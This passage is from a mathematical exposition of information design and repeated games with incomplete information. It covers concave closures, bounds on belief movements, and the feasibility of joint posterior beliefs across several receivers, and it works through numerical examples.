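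When the two fractions differ, multiplying both gives a tighter limit than using the larger one for every move. Between 0.2 and 0.3, the fractions are 2/3 for a rise and 7/8 for a fall. The chance of ten rises and ten falls is therefore at most (2/3 × 7/8)¹⁰, or about 0.5 per cent, whereas using 7/8 for all twenty moves gives a limit of about 7 per cent. Someone who expects to go back and forth between 20 and 30 per cent every few days for a year does not expect to reason as a Bayesian would.

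Repeated small swings can be more likely than repeated large ones. The probability of ten crossings between 0.49 and 0.51 is at most 67 per cent, and a belief that moves continuously and eventually reaches certainty can come close to that limit. Denain and Steinhardt also show that, whatever pattern a belief follows, its squared changes add up to at most p(1 − p) on average.

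## Revealing information through one's own moves in repeated games

People often give away what they know by acting on it. If an army has broken the enemy's code and responds to every message it reads, the enemy will soon change the code. Someone with private knowledge has to decide how much of it to use, because using it changes the other side's beliefs. Aumann and Maschler modelled this problem as a repeated game whose long-run solution is a concave closure.

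### The game and the value of ignoring one's knowledge

Each state ω has its own table of payoffs. The state is drawn once from the prior p, and only the *informed player* learns it. The two players then use that state's table for T rounds. In each round the informed player picks a row while the *uninformed player* picks a column, and the entry in the table is the amount the uninformed player owes the informed one. Both see the row and the column, but they settle the payments only after the last round, because earlier payments could reveal the state. Each player cares about the average payment per round.

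The informed player's strategy gives the probability of each row in each state, so it is a signal whose messages are rows. The uninformed player's belief is therefore a martingale.

If the informed player ignores the state, the opponent's belief stays at p, and the two players are in effect playing the average of the payoff tables, weighted by p. Let u(p) be the *value* of this average table, which is the expected payoff that the informed player can guarantee, and that the opponent can prevent them from exceeding, when both may randomise.

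### Three examples

Renault's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* gives three standard examples with two equally likely states, a and b. Each cell below lists one row of a payoff table from left to right, and p is the probability of state a.

| Game | Top, state a | Bottom, state a | Top, state b | Bottom, state b | u(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | p(1 − p) |
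| Second | 0, 0 | 0, −1 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −p(1 − p) |
| Third | 4, 0, 2 | 4, 0, −2 | 0, 4, −2 | 0, 4, 2 | the lowest of 4p, 4 − 4p and the distance from 4p to 2 |

In the first game, the informed player should reveal nothing in the long run, because u is concave and therefore equals its concave closure. Playing each row half the time in both states earns 0.25 in every round. Playing Top in state a and Bottom in state b earns 0.5 in the first round but reveals the state, so the opponent picks the column of zeros from then on and the average over T rounds is 0.5/T. This is less than 0.25 in any game of more than two rounds.

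In the second game, the informed player loses 0.25 per round by ignoring the state. If the player instead plays Top in state a and Bottom in state b, they lose nothing, and the opponent can't exploit what these moves reveal. Here u is convex, so the informed player should fully reveal the state.

In the third game, the informed player earns 0 in the long run by either revealing the state or ignoring it. If the informed player reveals the state, the opponent picks the middle column in state a and the left column in state b, where the payoffs are 0. If the informed player ignores the state, the opponent picks the right column, which averages 0 in both rows. But u reaches 1 at beliefs of 1/4 and 3/4, so its concave closure at 1/2 is also 1.

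The informed player can guarantee an expected payoff of at least 1 per round, whatever the opponent does, by splitting the opponent's belief in state a between 1/4 and 3/4. In state a they choose Top with probability 3/4 and Bottom with probability 1/4, and in state b they reverse these probabilities. They then play the chosen row in every round. After Top, the opponent's belief in state a is 3/4, and the average payoffs in that row are 3, 1 and 1. After Bottom, the belief is 1/4 and the averages are 1, 3 and 1.

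### Securing the concave closure

The same method works for any number of states. Let V be the concave closure of u, and let the posteriors q_m, with weights λ_m, be a split of the prior p that achieves V(p). The informed player privately draws m with the probabilities from the splitting formula, then plays the best mixture of rows for the average table at q_m in every round, without using the state again.

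Tomala shows why this guarantees V(p) by imagining that the opponent is told m. The opponent's belief would then be q_m, and the informed player would still get at least u(q_m) per round. An opponent who isn't told m has fewer ways to respond, so can't do better. The informed player therefore gets at least Σ_m λ_m u(q_m) = V(p) on average, for any number of rounds.

### Why the informed player can't do better in the long run

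Suppose for now that the uninformed player knows the informed player's strategy, and so can compute their own belief q_t after each round t. In the next round, the uninformed player plays the best mixture of columns for the average table at q_t. The informed player can then earn more than u(q_t) only by making their choice of row depend on the state, which moves the belief.

Renault's proof makes this link exact. Let π(i | ω) be the probability of row i in state ω, and let π̄(i) be its overall probability at the current belief. By Bayes's rule,

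π̄(i) |q_{t+1}(ω) − q_t(ω)| = q_t(ω) |π(i | ω) − π̄(i)|.

Summed over rows and states, the left side is the expected movement of the belief, and the right side measures how much the choice of row depends on the state. If no payoff exceeds M in absolute value, the informed player's expected gain over u(q_t) in that round is at most M times the expected movement.

Total movement is limited because, for a single state with prior probability p, the squared changes add up to at most p(1 − p) on average, as Denain and Steinhardt also show. The expected squared change in a round equals the rise in the average of q_t², which starts at p² and can't exceed p. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this limit on squared changes into a limit on their sizes:

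expected total movement over T rounds ≤ √( T p(1 − p) ).

From a prior of 0.5, the expected total movement of a belief is at most 5 over 100 rounds and at most 50 over 10,000. The limit on average movement per round falls from 0.05 to 0.005, so the gain from revealing more information fades.

The remaining part of the payoff, u(q_t), is never more than V(q_t). Because V is concave and the beliefs average to p, the expected value of V(q_t) is at most V(p). If v_T(p) is the value of the game with T rounds, then

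V(p) ≤ v_T(p) ≤ V(p) + (M/√T) Σ_ω √( p(ω)(1 − p(ω)) ).

As T grows, both bounds approach V(p), which is Aumann and Maschler's theorem. In the first example, M is 1 and the sum over the two states is also 1, so the 100-round game is worth between 0.25 and 0.35. The informed player can average 0.2525 per round by ignoring the state for 99 rounds and using it in the last, when the opponent can no longer respond.

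### How fast the advantage disappears

No better rate than 1/√T is possible in general. *The Maximal Variation of Martingales of Probabilities and Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Neyman, 2012) cites a game by Shmuel Zamir that attains it. Its payoff rows are (3, −1) and (−3, 1) in the first state, and (2, −2) and (−2, 2) in the second, and u is 0 at every belief. Suppose the informed player plays Top slightly more often in the first state and slightly less often in the second, keeping the overall chance of Top at one half. Top then raises the belief in the first state by m, and Bottom lowers it by m. The payoffs then give the informed player exactly m on average, whichever column the opponent picks.

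In this game the informed player's payoff comes, in effect, from moving the opponent's belief. If m is 1/(4√T), the belief will probably not reach 0 or 1 within T rounds, so the average payoff is close to 1/(4√T).

With many states, the sum in the bound can be too large to be useful. For 1,000 equally likely states and 100 rounds, the bound on total movement, added up over the states, is 316, although beliefs can't move by more than 2 per round, or 200 in all. Neyman proves that the total is at most √(2T H(p)), where H(p) is the entropy of the prior. Here that is about 37, so the informed player can get at most 0.37M per round more than V(p).

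### Playing well without knowing the opponent's strategy

To compute the belief q_t, the uninformed player must know the informed player's strategy, and in practice may not know it. The uninformed player can instead use prices y(ω) on the states, like those used to prove a split optimal in the persuasion problem, but with u as the payoff. At these prices, the value of the prior is V(p).

For each state, the uninformed player keeps a running average of what they would owe if that state were true, which they can compute because they know the tables and see the moves. When some averages exceed their prices, the player divides each excess by the total excess, treats the results as a belief, and plays the best mixture of columns for that belief.

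In the third example, both prices are 1. If the averages so far are 1.3 for state a and 1.1 for state b, the excesses are 0.3 and 0.1, which give a belief of 3/4 on state a and 1/4 on state b. The middle column is a best choice at that belief. It adds a payoff of 0 to the average for state a, where the excess is larger, and 4 to the average for state b.

David Blackwell's theory of games with several payoffs at once shows that the expected excesses shrink at least as fast as a constant divided by √T, whatever the informed player does. The uninformed player therefore loses at most about y(ω) per round in each state, and at most about V(p) per round when averaged over the states. Renault credits Elon Kohlberg with showing that this strategy is optimal in the infinitely repeated game.

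### How the game differs from persuasion

The calculation is the same as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's persuasion problem, with u in place of the sender's payoff v. In that problem, a sender whose interests are exactly opposed to the receiver's should say nothing. Here, the informed player may gain by revealing information to an opponent, because the informed player also acts. Choosing the best row for each belief tends to make u convex, while the opponent's choice of column tends to make it concave. If the rows didn't affect payoffs, u would be concave and the informed player would have no reason to reveal anything.

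The informed player also makes no commitment. The prosecutor in the persuasion problem has to report whatever the investigation finds, but nobody can check that the informed player used a lottery to choose a row. In the third example, the informed player could always choose Top in state a, but would gain nothing, because an opponent who uses the price strategy holds them to about 1 per round in state a whichever row they play. The lottery earns 1 in each state, so both rows must earn 1, and the informed player is willing to randomise as planned.

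Tomala describes the same kind of indifference in cheap talk, where an informed sender can send any message and the message does not directly affect payoffs. One of Tomala's examples has an equilibrium with the same split of 1/2 into 1/4 and 3/4. Both messages give the sender a payoff of 3 in either state, so the sender has no reason to depart from the lottery. Without commitment, a sender randomises between messages only when indifferent between them. A prosecutor who privately knew the truth and could say anything would always claim guilt, so the judge would learn nothing.

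A persuader's messages affect payoffs only through beliefs, but a row also affects them directly. In the first example, revealing the state gains 0.25 in the current round and loses 0.25 in every later one. The total loss from a revealing move therefore depends on how many rounds remain, which is why a short game can be worth more than V(p).

*On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value* (Shaiderman, 2025) studies repeated persuasion when the state changes at random between rounds. If these changes leave the prior unaltered, a more patient sender never gets a higher average payoff. The same is true of the informed player in the corresponding repeated game.

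### Other payoffs and information on both sides

Some goals depend on the whole course of play and can't be written as an average of payments. For example, a research firm may succeed only if breakthroughs are frequent enough in the long run. In *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) consider infinite games whose payoff doesn't change if finitely many moves change. Such payoffs, called *tail measurable*, include long-run averages but not discounted sums, in which early rounds count for more.

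They prove that the *maxmin value*, the most the informed player can guarantee, is still the concave closure of u, where u(p) is now the value of the infinite game if neither player knows the state. The informed player needs to reveal information only once, at the start. Revealing it gradually has no advantage, because the opponent can wait until the informed player has finished, and the rounds spent waiting don't affect the payoff.

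The proof fixes the informed player's strategy and has the uninformed player play well given their current belief, restarting whenever that belief has changed appreciably. Since the belief converges, they restart only finitely many times. But the uninformed player can't compute their belief without knowing the informed player's strategy, and there are no payments from which to keep running averages. They may therefore have no single strategy that holds the informed player to V(p) whatever the informed player does, in which case the game has no value.

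In their example, the players take turns and each move is left or right. The payoff to the informed player depends on who plays left infinitely often:

| Who plays left infinitely often | State one | State two |
|---|---|---|
| The uninformed player, whatever the other does | −1 | 2 |
| Only the informed player | −2 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

With equally likely states, the informed player can guarantee only 1/4, by splitting the uninformed player's belief in state one into 0 and 2/3. But if the uninformed player has to fix a strategy first, an informed player who knows that strategy can play right until it is almost certain whether the uninformed player would keep playing left forever if the informed player always played right.

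If so, the informed player keeps playing right in both states and gets −1 or 2, which averages 1/2. If not, the informed player keeps playing right in state one and gets 0, but switches to left in state two and gets at least 1, so the average is at least 1/2. So the uninformed player has no strategy, fixed in advance, that holds the informed player below 1/2, apart from an arbitrarily small error, although the informed player can guarantee only 1/4. Castellon Koltun and colleagues show that the gap remains when the payoff depends only on how often each player plays left.

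With ordinary payments, the theorem is less sensitive to how players weigh early and late rounds. Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, states without proof that each player has a strategy that stays nearly optimal under all sufficiently similar weightings, provided later rounds never count for more than earlier ones. Limited revelation can still be enough when the players' interests are not exactly opposed. For a class of two-state games with patient players, Pęski (2008), in *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side*, finds that equilibria in which the informed player reveals information in a bounded number of rounds can approximate every equilibrium payoff.

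If each player knows something the other doesn't, both players' beliefs can change, and u has to be made concave in one belief and convex in the other. The order of these two steps can matter. Renault gives an example in which the first player can guarantee only −1/4 in the infinitely repeated game, while the second can't hold the first below 0. The infinitely repeated game therefore has no value, although the values of the finitely repeated games still converge.

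## Splitting the beliefs of several people at once

When several people share a prior and see different messages, each person's posteriors must still average to the prior. This condition is sufficient for one person but not for several, because everyone is learning about the same fact, which limits the combinations of beliefs that can occur.

### Two people who disagree as often as possible

Suppose Ann and Ben both give a claim a probability of 1/2, and we want each to end at 1/4 or 3/4 with equal chances. By the splitting lemma, a signal can do this for either of them alone. But no signal can make them disagree every time. If it did, Ann would be at 3/4 in exactly the cases where Ben is at 1/4, and the claim can't be true in both three quarters and one quarter of those cases.

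We can bound how often Ann and Ben disagree by considering each state separately. When the claim is true, Ann's belief is 1/4 with probability (1/2 × 1/4)/(1/2) = 1/4 by the splitting formula, and the same holds for Ben's. They disagree only if one of them is at 1/4, which has probability at most 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. When the claim is false, they disagree only if one of them is at 3/4, which again has probability at most 1/2. The overall probability of disagreement is therefore at most 1/2.

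A signal reaches this limit if Ann and Ben never lean the wrong way together:

| Ann | Ben | Probability if true | Probability if false | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Ann's belief is 3/4 with probability 3/4 if the claim is true and with probability 1/4 if it is false, so 3/4 is the correct posterior. All four combinations of Ann's and Ben's beliefs are equally likely, so Ann cannot infer anything about Ben's belief from her own, even though both beliefs carry information about the same claim. If their messages were independent within each state, as with two separate tests, they would disagree only 37.5 per cent of the time, rather than half.

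In *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, Arieli and colleagues solve the general case, in which each person ends at r or 1 − r. The highest probability of disagreement is 2(1 − r), which is 10 per cent when r = 0.95 and two thirds when r = 2/3. So when r = 2/3, someone who ends at 2/3 can correctly think the other person is probably at 1/3.

### A test for any two people

Let A be any set of beliefs that Ann might hold, and B any set that Ben might hold. Write T₁(A) for the sum of Ann's beliefs in A, each multiplied by its probability, and T₂(B) for the same sum for Ben. A joint distribution of their beliefs is possible if and only if, for every choice of A and B,

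P(Ann in A, Ben not in B) ≥ T₁(A) − T₂(B) ≥ −P(Ann not in A, Ben in B).

Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera proved an equivalent condition in 1995, and Arieli and colleagues put it in this form. T₁(A) is the probability that the claim is true and Ann's belief is in A, because the claim is true with probability q when her belief is q. The middle term compares the true cases in which Ann's belief is in A with those in which Ben's is in B. The first group can be larger than the second only because of cases in which Ann's belief is in A and Ben's is not in B, which gives the left-hand inequality. Swapping Ann and Ben gives the other one. Proving that the condition is also sufficient requires a deeper theorem about distributions with given totals.

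For Ann and Ben, let A contain only 3/4 and B only 1/4. The middle term is then 1/2 × 3/4 − 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/4. Ann's belief is in A and Ben's is not in B exactly when both are at 3/4, so both are at 3/4 with probability at least 1/4. Since Ann is at 3/4 half the time, she is at 3/4 while Ben is at 1/4 with probability at most 1/4. Swapping the names gives the same bound for the opposite disagreement, so they disagree with probability at most 1/2, as before.

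The number of checks grows quickly with the number of possible beliefs. If each person has four, there are 16 choices of A and 16 of B, or 256 pairs. Checking only intervals of beliefs, though less work, can miss impossible distributions. Arieli and colleagues construct one that passes the test for all intervals.

The test even allows two people's beliefs to be independent and spread uniformly from 0 to 1. One way to produce such beliefs is to draw a pair of numbers that add up to more than 1 if the claim is true, or less than 1 if it is false, and tell each person one number. More generally, two people can have independent beliefs with the same distribution, symmetric around a prior of 1/2, exactly when that distribution is a mean-preserving contraction of the uniform one. The averages of the lower and upper halves of the uniform distribution are 1/4 and 3/4, so if each person's belief takes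 one of two equally likely values, independently of the other person's, those values can't be further apart than 1/4 and 3/4.

### Agreeing to disagree, and trading on it

Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem is a special case of the test. Two people have *common knowledge* of something if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (2025) gives the theorem in its usual form: if two Bayesians with a common prior have common knowledge of their posteriors for an event, those posteriors are equal. To get this from the test, we choose A and B so that Ann's belief is in A exactly when Ben's is in B. Both outer terms are then zero, so T₁(A) = T₂(B). If each set contains a single belief, the two beliefs must be equal.

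The test also covers cases where common knowledge almost holds. If Ann's belief is in A while Ben's is outside B at most 1 per cent of the time, and Ben's is in B while Ann's is outside A at most 1 per cent of the time, then T₁(A) and T₂(B) differ by at most 0.01.

A related result in economics is that people with a common prior have no reason to trade just because they have different information. Arieli and colleagues use this result to explain the test. Suppose a broker who knows both Ann's and Ben's beliefs trades tickets that pay 1 if the claim is true. The broker sells Ann a ticket for 3/4 whenever her belief is 3/4, and buys one from Ben for 1/4 whenever his belief is 1/4. Each offer depends only on the belief of the person receiving it, so they learn nothing from it and still consider the price fair. Ann and Ben therefore both break even on average, so the broker must too.

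On average the broker takes in 3/8 and pays out 1/8, a surplus of 1/4. If Ann and Ben always disagreed, the broker could pass Ben's ticket to Ann every time and keep the surplus. To break even, the broker must sometimes sell Ann a ticket without having bought one from Ben, which happens when both are at 3/4. Each such sale costs the broker at most 1, so both must be at 3/4 in at least a quarter of cases.

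### Three or more people

With three people, every pair can pass the test even though no signal can produce all three people's beliefs together. Herings, Karos and Kerman (2023), in *Belief inducibility and informativeness*, give an example with a prior of 1/6. Half the time, all three people end at 0. The rest of the time, one of them, chosen at random, ends at 0 and the other two at 1/2. Each person is at 1/2 with probability 1/3, so each person's average belief is 1/6, which matches the prior. Any two of them could hold these beliefs if the claim were true exactly when both are at 1/2. But at least one of the three is always certain that the claim is false, so it could never be true, and the prior would have to be 0.

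The broker argument extends to any number of people. The broker may now buy up to one ticket from each person, or sell them up to one, depending on that person's belief. Let a_i be the number of tickets sold to person i, which is negative if the broker buys, and let x_i be their belief. Arieli and colleagues prove that a joint distribution is possible if and only if every such scheme satisfies

E[ Σ_i a_i x_i ] ≤ E[ max(0, Σ_i a_i) ].

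The left-hand side is the broker's average takings, and the right-hand side is the most that supplying the missing tickets could cost on average. Suppose three people have independent beliefs, each uniformly distributed from 0 to 1. A broker who sells a ticket to everyone above 2/3 and buys one from everyone below 1/3 takes in 2/3 on average and has to supply an average of 5/9 of a ticket. The average profit would be at least 1/9, so three people cannot have these beliefs, though two people can.

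Finding the right scheme takes ingenuity. When there are finitely many beliefs, Herings and colleagues offer a condition that a computer can check directly, for any finite number of people and states. Let b be a combination of beliefs, one for each person, and let t(ω, b) be the probability that the state is ω and the combination is b. Provided each person's beliefs average to the prior, the distribution is possible exactly when some nonnegative numbers t satisfy

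Σ_ω t(ω, b) = P(b) for every combination b;

Σ_{b: b_i = q} t(ω, b) = q(ω) × P(person i holds q) for every person i, belief q and state ω.

The first line gives each combination its required probability, and the second is Bayes's rule for each person. For one person, the second line fixes every entry, and t is the table of states and messages used for the splitting lemma. For several people, it fixes only certain sums of entries, but linear programming can find a nonnegative solution or show that none exists. If there is a solution, the signal that sends b in state ω with probability t(ω, b)/p(ω) produces the distribution. In the impossible three-person example, the only solution to the equations has t equal to 1/12 in the true state for each combination with two people at 1/2, and −1/12 for the combination with everyone at 0.

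The equations can also have more than one solution. For one person, a split determines the signal apart from trivial differences, but Herings and colleagues show that this is not true for two people. For example, suppose the prior is 1/3 and each person ends at 1/2 or 1/4. Both are at 1/4 with probability 1/2, and each of the other three combinations has probability 1/6. When both people are at 1/2, the claim is certainly true under one possible signal but true only half the time under another. Each person's beliefs are the same under both signals, but someone who saw both people's messages would learn much more from the first signal.

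A combination of beliefs can occur with some positive probability if there is at least one state that everybody considers possible. Ann can't be certain that a claim is true while Ben is certain it is false, but she can be certain while Ben gives it a probability of 0.01. This can't happen often, though. From a prior of 1/2, Ben can hold that belief in at most 0.5/0.99 of cases, and the claim is true in only 1 per cent of those, so the two beliefs can occur together in at most about 1 in 200 cases.

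### A whole population

Pollsters usually know how many people hold each view, but not who holds it. Arieli and Babichenko (2022), in *A Population's Feasible Posterior Beliefs*, show that the problem is much easier when only these numbers matter. Suppose everyone starts with belief 1/2 that a claim is true and ends at 1/4 or 3/4. When the claim is true, each person ends at 3/4 with probability 3/4, so the share of people at 3/4 averages 3/4. When it is false, the share averages 1/4. The distribution of the share must therefore be a mean-preserving spread of the distribution that puts equal weight on 1/4 and 3/4.

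Every such spread is possible. A sender can divide the distribution of the share into two equally likely parts, one averaging 3/4 and the other 1/4, and draw a share from the first part if the claim is true or from the second if it is false. The sender then chooses that share of people at random and sends them the message for 3/4. Since the share averages 1/2 overall, such a division exists whenever the top half of its distribution averages at least 3/4.

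With nine people, the number whose belief is 3/4 can be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 9, because the top half of those values averages 7/9 of the group, which is above 3/4. It can't be equally likely to take any value from 1 to 8, because the top half then averages only 13/18, or about 0.72. The condition therefore limits how evenly a population can be divided. With two people, it again limits the probability of disagreement to 1/2.

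The same check shows how many people can have independent beliefs of 1/4 or 3/4. With three people, the top half of the share's distribution averages exactly 3/4, so independence is possible if the majority is always right. With four people, the average is 0.69, so independence is impossible. Arieli and colleagues prove that, unless beliefs always equal the prior, identically distributed independent beliefs become impossible once there are enough people.

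Arieli and Babichenko find that telling half the people the truth and the other half nothing maximizes the variance of beliefs in a population with an even number of people.

### How often two experts can be far apart

Forecasters with different sources sometimes give wildly different probabilities. Burdzy and Pitman (2019), in *Bounds on the probability of radically different opinions*, asked how often this can happen if both are Bayesians who started from the same prior. For any gap g greater than 1/2, the answer is

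P( |x₁ − x₂| ≥ g ) ≤ 2(1 − g)/(2 − g).

They proved this when each expert has only two possible opinions, and Burdzy and Pal (2019) proved it in general in *Contradictory predictions*. For a gap of at least 0.9, the limit is 0.2/1.1, or about 18 per cent.

An example with eleven equally likely cases reaches this limit. The claim is true in nine of them. The first expert can recognise one of the two false cases, and the second can recognise the other. An expert who doesn't recognise the case gives the claim a probability of 9/10, so in both false cases one expert's probability is 0 and the other's is 9/10. The prior is 9/11, but mixing this example with its mirror image reaches the same limit for any prior from 2/11 to 9/11.

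The general proof is long, but a slightly weaker limit of 2(1 − g) is easy to prove. If two experts are 0.9 apart, one is at 0.1 or below and the other is at 0.9 or above, so one of them gives the true outcome a probability of 0.1 or less. An expert whose beliefs are correct on average does this at most 10 per cent of the time, so two such experts can be 0.9 apart at most 20 per cent of the time.

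There is no limit of this kind for gaps of 1/2 or less. If one expert learns the truth and the other stays at a prior of 1/2, their beliefs are always 1/2 apart. The average gap, however, is at most 2p(1 − p), where p is the prior. It reaches this maximum when one expert learns the truth and the other learns nothing. For a claim with a prior of 0.01, the average gap is therefore below 0.02.

If the experts' opinions are independent, large gaps are rarer. Cichomski and Petrov (2022) show in *A combinatorial proof of the Burdzy–Pitman conjecture* that the limit is then 2g(1 − g). For a gap of 0.9, the limit falls only from 18.2 to 18.0 per cent, but for a gap of 0.6 it falls from 57 to 48 per cent.

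### Matching beliefs within each state

The first argument about Ann and Ben took each state separately. In *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions*, Arieli and colleagues prove that this always works. Within a state, people's beliefs can be combined in any way, as long as the probabilities of each person's beliefs in each state could come from a one-person signal. This is because Ann updates only on her own message, and what she infers from it depends on how often she gets it in each state, not on how it is paired with Ben's.

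A sender with several receivers therefore chooses a split of the prior for each receiver and a way to pair the resulting messages in each state. Choosing the pairing is an *optimal transport* problem. The original problem was to find the cheapest way to move goods from producers to consumers when the supply and demand at each place are fixed. Here Ann's beliefs in a given state are the supply, Ben's are the demand, and the sender's payoff from each pair of beliefs replaces the cost of moving goods between two places.

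For instance, a manager may want at least one of two workers to stay optimistic when a project is in trouble. Let the prior probability that the project is sound be 1/2. If the project is in trouble, the manager's payoff is the higher of the two workers' beliefs that it is sound; otherwise the payoff is zero. If the manager says nothing, both beliefs stay at 1/2, and the expected payoff is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The best signal tells both workers that the project is sound when it is. When the project is in trouble, the signal tells one worker, chosen at random, that it is sound and tells the other the truth. Hearing that the project is sound raises a worker's belief to 2/3. One worker always hears this when the project is in trouble, so the manager's expected payoff is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

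Ordinary concavification fails with several receivers. Suppose the sender gets 1 if one person is certain that the claim is true while the other is certain that it is false, and 0 otherwise. The pair of beliefs (1/2, 1/2) is halfway between (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the concave closure there is 1. But the sender can only get 0, because no signal can make the two people certain of opposite things. Arieli and colleagues replace concavity with the property that makes it useful, which is that revealing nothing is optimal at every prior. When payoffs are continuous, the sender's best value is the lowest value at the prior among continuous payoff functions that have this property and are nowhere below the sender's own. With one receiver, this gives V again.

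In practice, one can prove that a signal is optimal with prices on the states, as for a single receiver, plus an adjustment for each person. Let y(ω) be the price of state ω, and let f_i(ω, x_i) be an adjustment that depends on the state and on person i's belief. Require

Σ_ω x_i(ω) f_i(ω, x_i) = 0 for every person and belief.

Suppose y(ω) + Σ_i f_i(ω, x_i) is at least the sender's payoff for every state ω and every combination of beliefs x_i, where each adjustment f_i(ω, x_i) averages to zero when ω is drawn from x_i. Then no signal can give the sender an expected payoff above Σ_ω p(ω) y(ω). The adjustments drop out of the expected payoff because, when person i's belief is x_i, the state is ω with probability x_i(ω).

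For Ann and Ben, let the payoff be 1 if one is at 1/4 and the other at 3/4, and 0 otherwise. Set both prices to 1/2. Add 3/4 for each person who leans the wrong way, and subtract 1/4 for each who leans the right way. Someone at 3/4 is right three quarters of the time, so the adjustment averages −3/16 + 3/16 = 0, and the same holds at 1/4. Leave other beliefs unadjusted. If one person is right and the other wrong, the total is 1/2 + 3/4 − 1/4 = 1, which equals the payoff. In all other cases the payoff is 0, and the total is 0 if both are right and positive otherwise. The total is therefore never below the payoff, and it averages 1/2, so the probability that one is at 1/4 and the other at 3/4 is at most 1/2. This holds for any prior, even if Ann and Ben sometimes hold other beliefs.

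The method takes more work than for one receiver because it needs an adjustment for every possible belief. Kravchenko (2024), in *Coherent distributions*, uses it to find how strongly two people's beliefs can move in opposite directions. For a prior p between 1/3 and 2/3, the covariance of their beliefs can't be below −p(1 − p)/8, which is −1/32 when p = 1/2.

The best signals can also be more complicated with two receivers than with one. With two states and one receiver, two posteriors are always enough. Burdzy and Pitman conjectured that two receivers would never need more than two beliefs each, and so at most four pairs. Later work refuted this, and Kravchenko shows that even some simple quadratic payoffs in the two beliefs require arbitrarily many pairs.

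### When some people see others' messages

The results so far assume that each person sees only their own message. In an organisation, a manager may also see their subordinates' messages. The manager's beliefs must then average to the prior and also to each subordinate's belief, given what that subordinate has seen.

*Designing Information in a Forest* gives an example with three managers, each deciding whether to buy a product. The prior probability that it is good is 1/2. The first manager buys at a belief of 1/2 or more, while the second and third need at least 2/3. The supplier wants at least two of them to buy.

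| Who sees what | Highest chance that at least two buy |
|---|---|
| Each sees only their own message | 1 |
| The first also sees the other two messages | 5/6 |
| The first sees all three, and the second sees the third's | 3/4 |

With private messages, the supplier tells the first manager nothing and sends the other two the same kind of messages as the two workers received. At least one of those two managers always ends at 2/3, so at least two of the three managers buy. If the first manager could see both messages, they would know the product is bad whenever the messages differ, and would not buy. In the last row, the supplier can do no better than send everyone the same message, splitting the prior into 0 and 2/3.

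## When the signal is restricted or the receiver does not update by the same rule

Concavification assumes that the sender can build any signal and must keep to it, and that the receiver shares the sender's prior and updates by Bayes's rule. If one of these assumptions fails, some splits may be unavailable, or the receiver's beliefs may no longer average to the prior. In most cases we can still concavify after changing the payoff function or the set of permitted splits.

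### Too few messages

A sender with only k messages can produce at most k posteriors. The sender can still produce any Bayes plausible split into k or fewer posteriors, because the splitting formula needs only one message per posterior. The limit does not lower the sender's maximum expected payoff if k is at least the number of states or the number of actions.

When k is smaller, *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* replaces V with the highest payoff from averaging at most k points on the graph of v. This function need not be concave, because a mixture of two splits with k posteriors each can have up to 2k posteriors. A linear function of beliefs that is never below v still gives an upper bound, but there may be no permitted split that reaches it, so the sender has to search among the splits. With finitely many actions, the sender only has to search a finite set.

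In the paper's example, a politician advertises to voters. A voter may be opposed to the politician, weakly aligned or strongly aligned, with prior probabilities 0.65, 0.1 and 0.25. Voters click on the advertisement if they think the probability of weak alignment is at least 2/3, and donate if they think the probability of strong alignment is at least 2/3. The politician values a click and a donation equally.

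With three messages, the politician gets clicks with probability 0.1/(2/3) = 0.15 and donations with probability 0.25/(2/3) = 0.375, for a total of 0.525. With two messages, only one can produce a response, so the maximum is 0.375. The politician can achieve this by sending one message to all aligned voters and a few opposed ones, and the other message to the remaining opposed voters. The posteriors are (0.067, 0.267, 0.667) and (1, 0, 0).

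Under the paper's payoffs, this raises the voter's average payoff from about 44 with three messages to about 56, so a voter could want the politician to have fewer messages. But the politician would do equally well by grouping the weakly aligned voters with the opposed ones, which would give the voter only about 31.

### Constraints on the signal

Sometimes a signal must also meet a requirement on average, such as a minimum level of accuracy. Let g(q) be posterior q's contribution to the requirement, and let γ be the level required. The split must then satisfy Σ_m λ_m g(q_m) ≥ γ as well as averaging to the prior. *Constrained Information Design* (Doval and Skreta, 2021) proves that with N states and K such constraints, the sender needs at most N + K posteriors. An inequality that the best split satisfies strictly doesn't count towards K.

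A constraint can require an additional posterior. Suppose a client thinks two possibilities are equally likely. An adviser earns a fee of 1 if the client's belief stays at exactly 0.5, but a rule requires the adviser to reveal the truth at least half the time. The best signal reveals the truth exactly half the time and nothing otherwise, so it produces posteriors of 0, 0.5 and 1. With only two posteriors, the adviser cannot both obey the rule and earn a fee, because if one posterior is 0.5, the other must be too.

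The general method is to put a multiplier t on the constraint, concavify v(q) + t g(q), evaluate the result at the prior and subtract tγ. For any t ≥ 0, this gives an upper bound on the sender's best value, and Doval and Skreta show that the lowest such bound equals it. In the adviser's case, the lowest bound is at t = 1, where silence and full disclosure give the same expected value of v(q) + g(q). Silence violates the constraint and full disclosure earns nothing, so the adviser has to mix them, which takes three posteriors.

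A constrained sender may still need only two posteriors. In Doval and Skreta's version of the prosecutor example, the judge has time to use either the prosecutor's investigation or an outside source of information, but not both, so the investigation must be at least as useful to the judge as the outside source. Suppose the prior is 0.3 and the outside source would lead to just verdicts 80 per cent of the time. If the prosecutor splits the prior into 0 and b, where b is at least 0.5, the conviction rate is 0.3/b and the rate of just verdicts is 1.3 − 0.3/b. Each extra percentage point of just verdicts therefore lowers the conviction rate by one point. The prosecutor's best choice is b = 0.6, which gives just verdicts exactly 80 per cent of the time and a conviction rate of 50 per cent.

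### A sender who cannot commit

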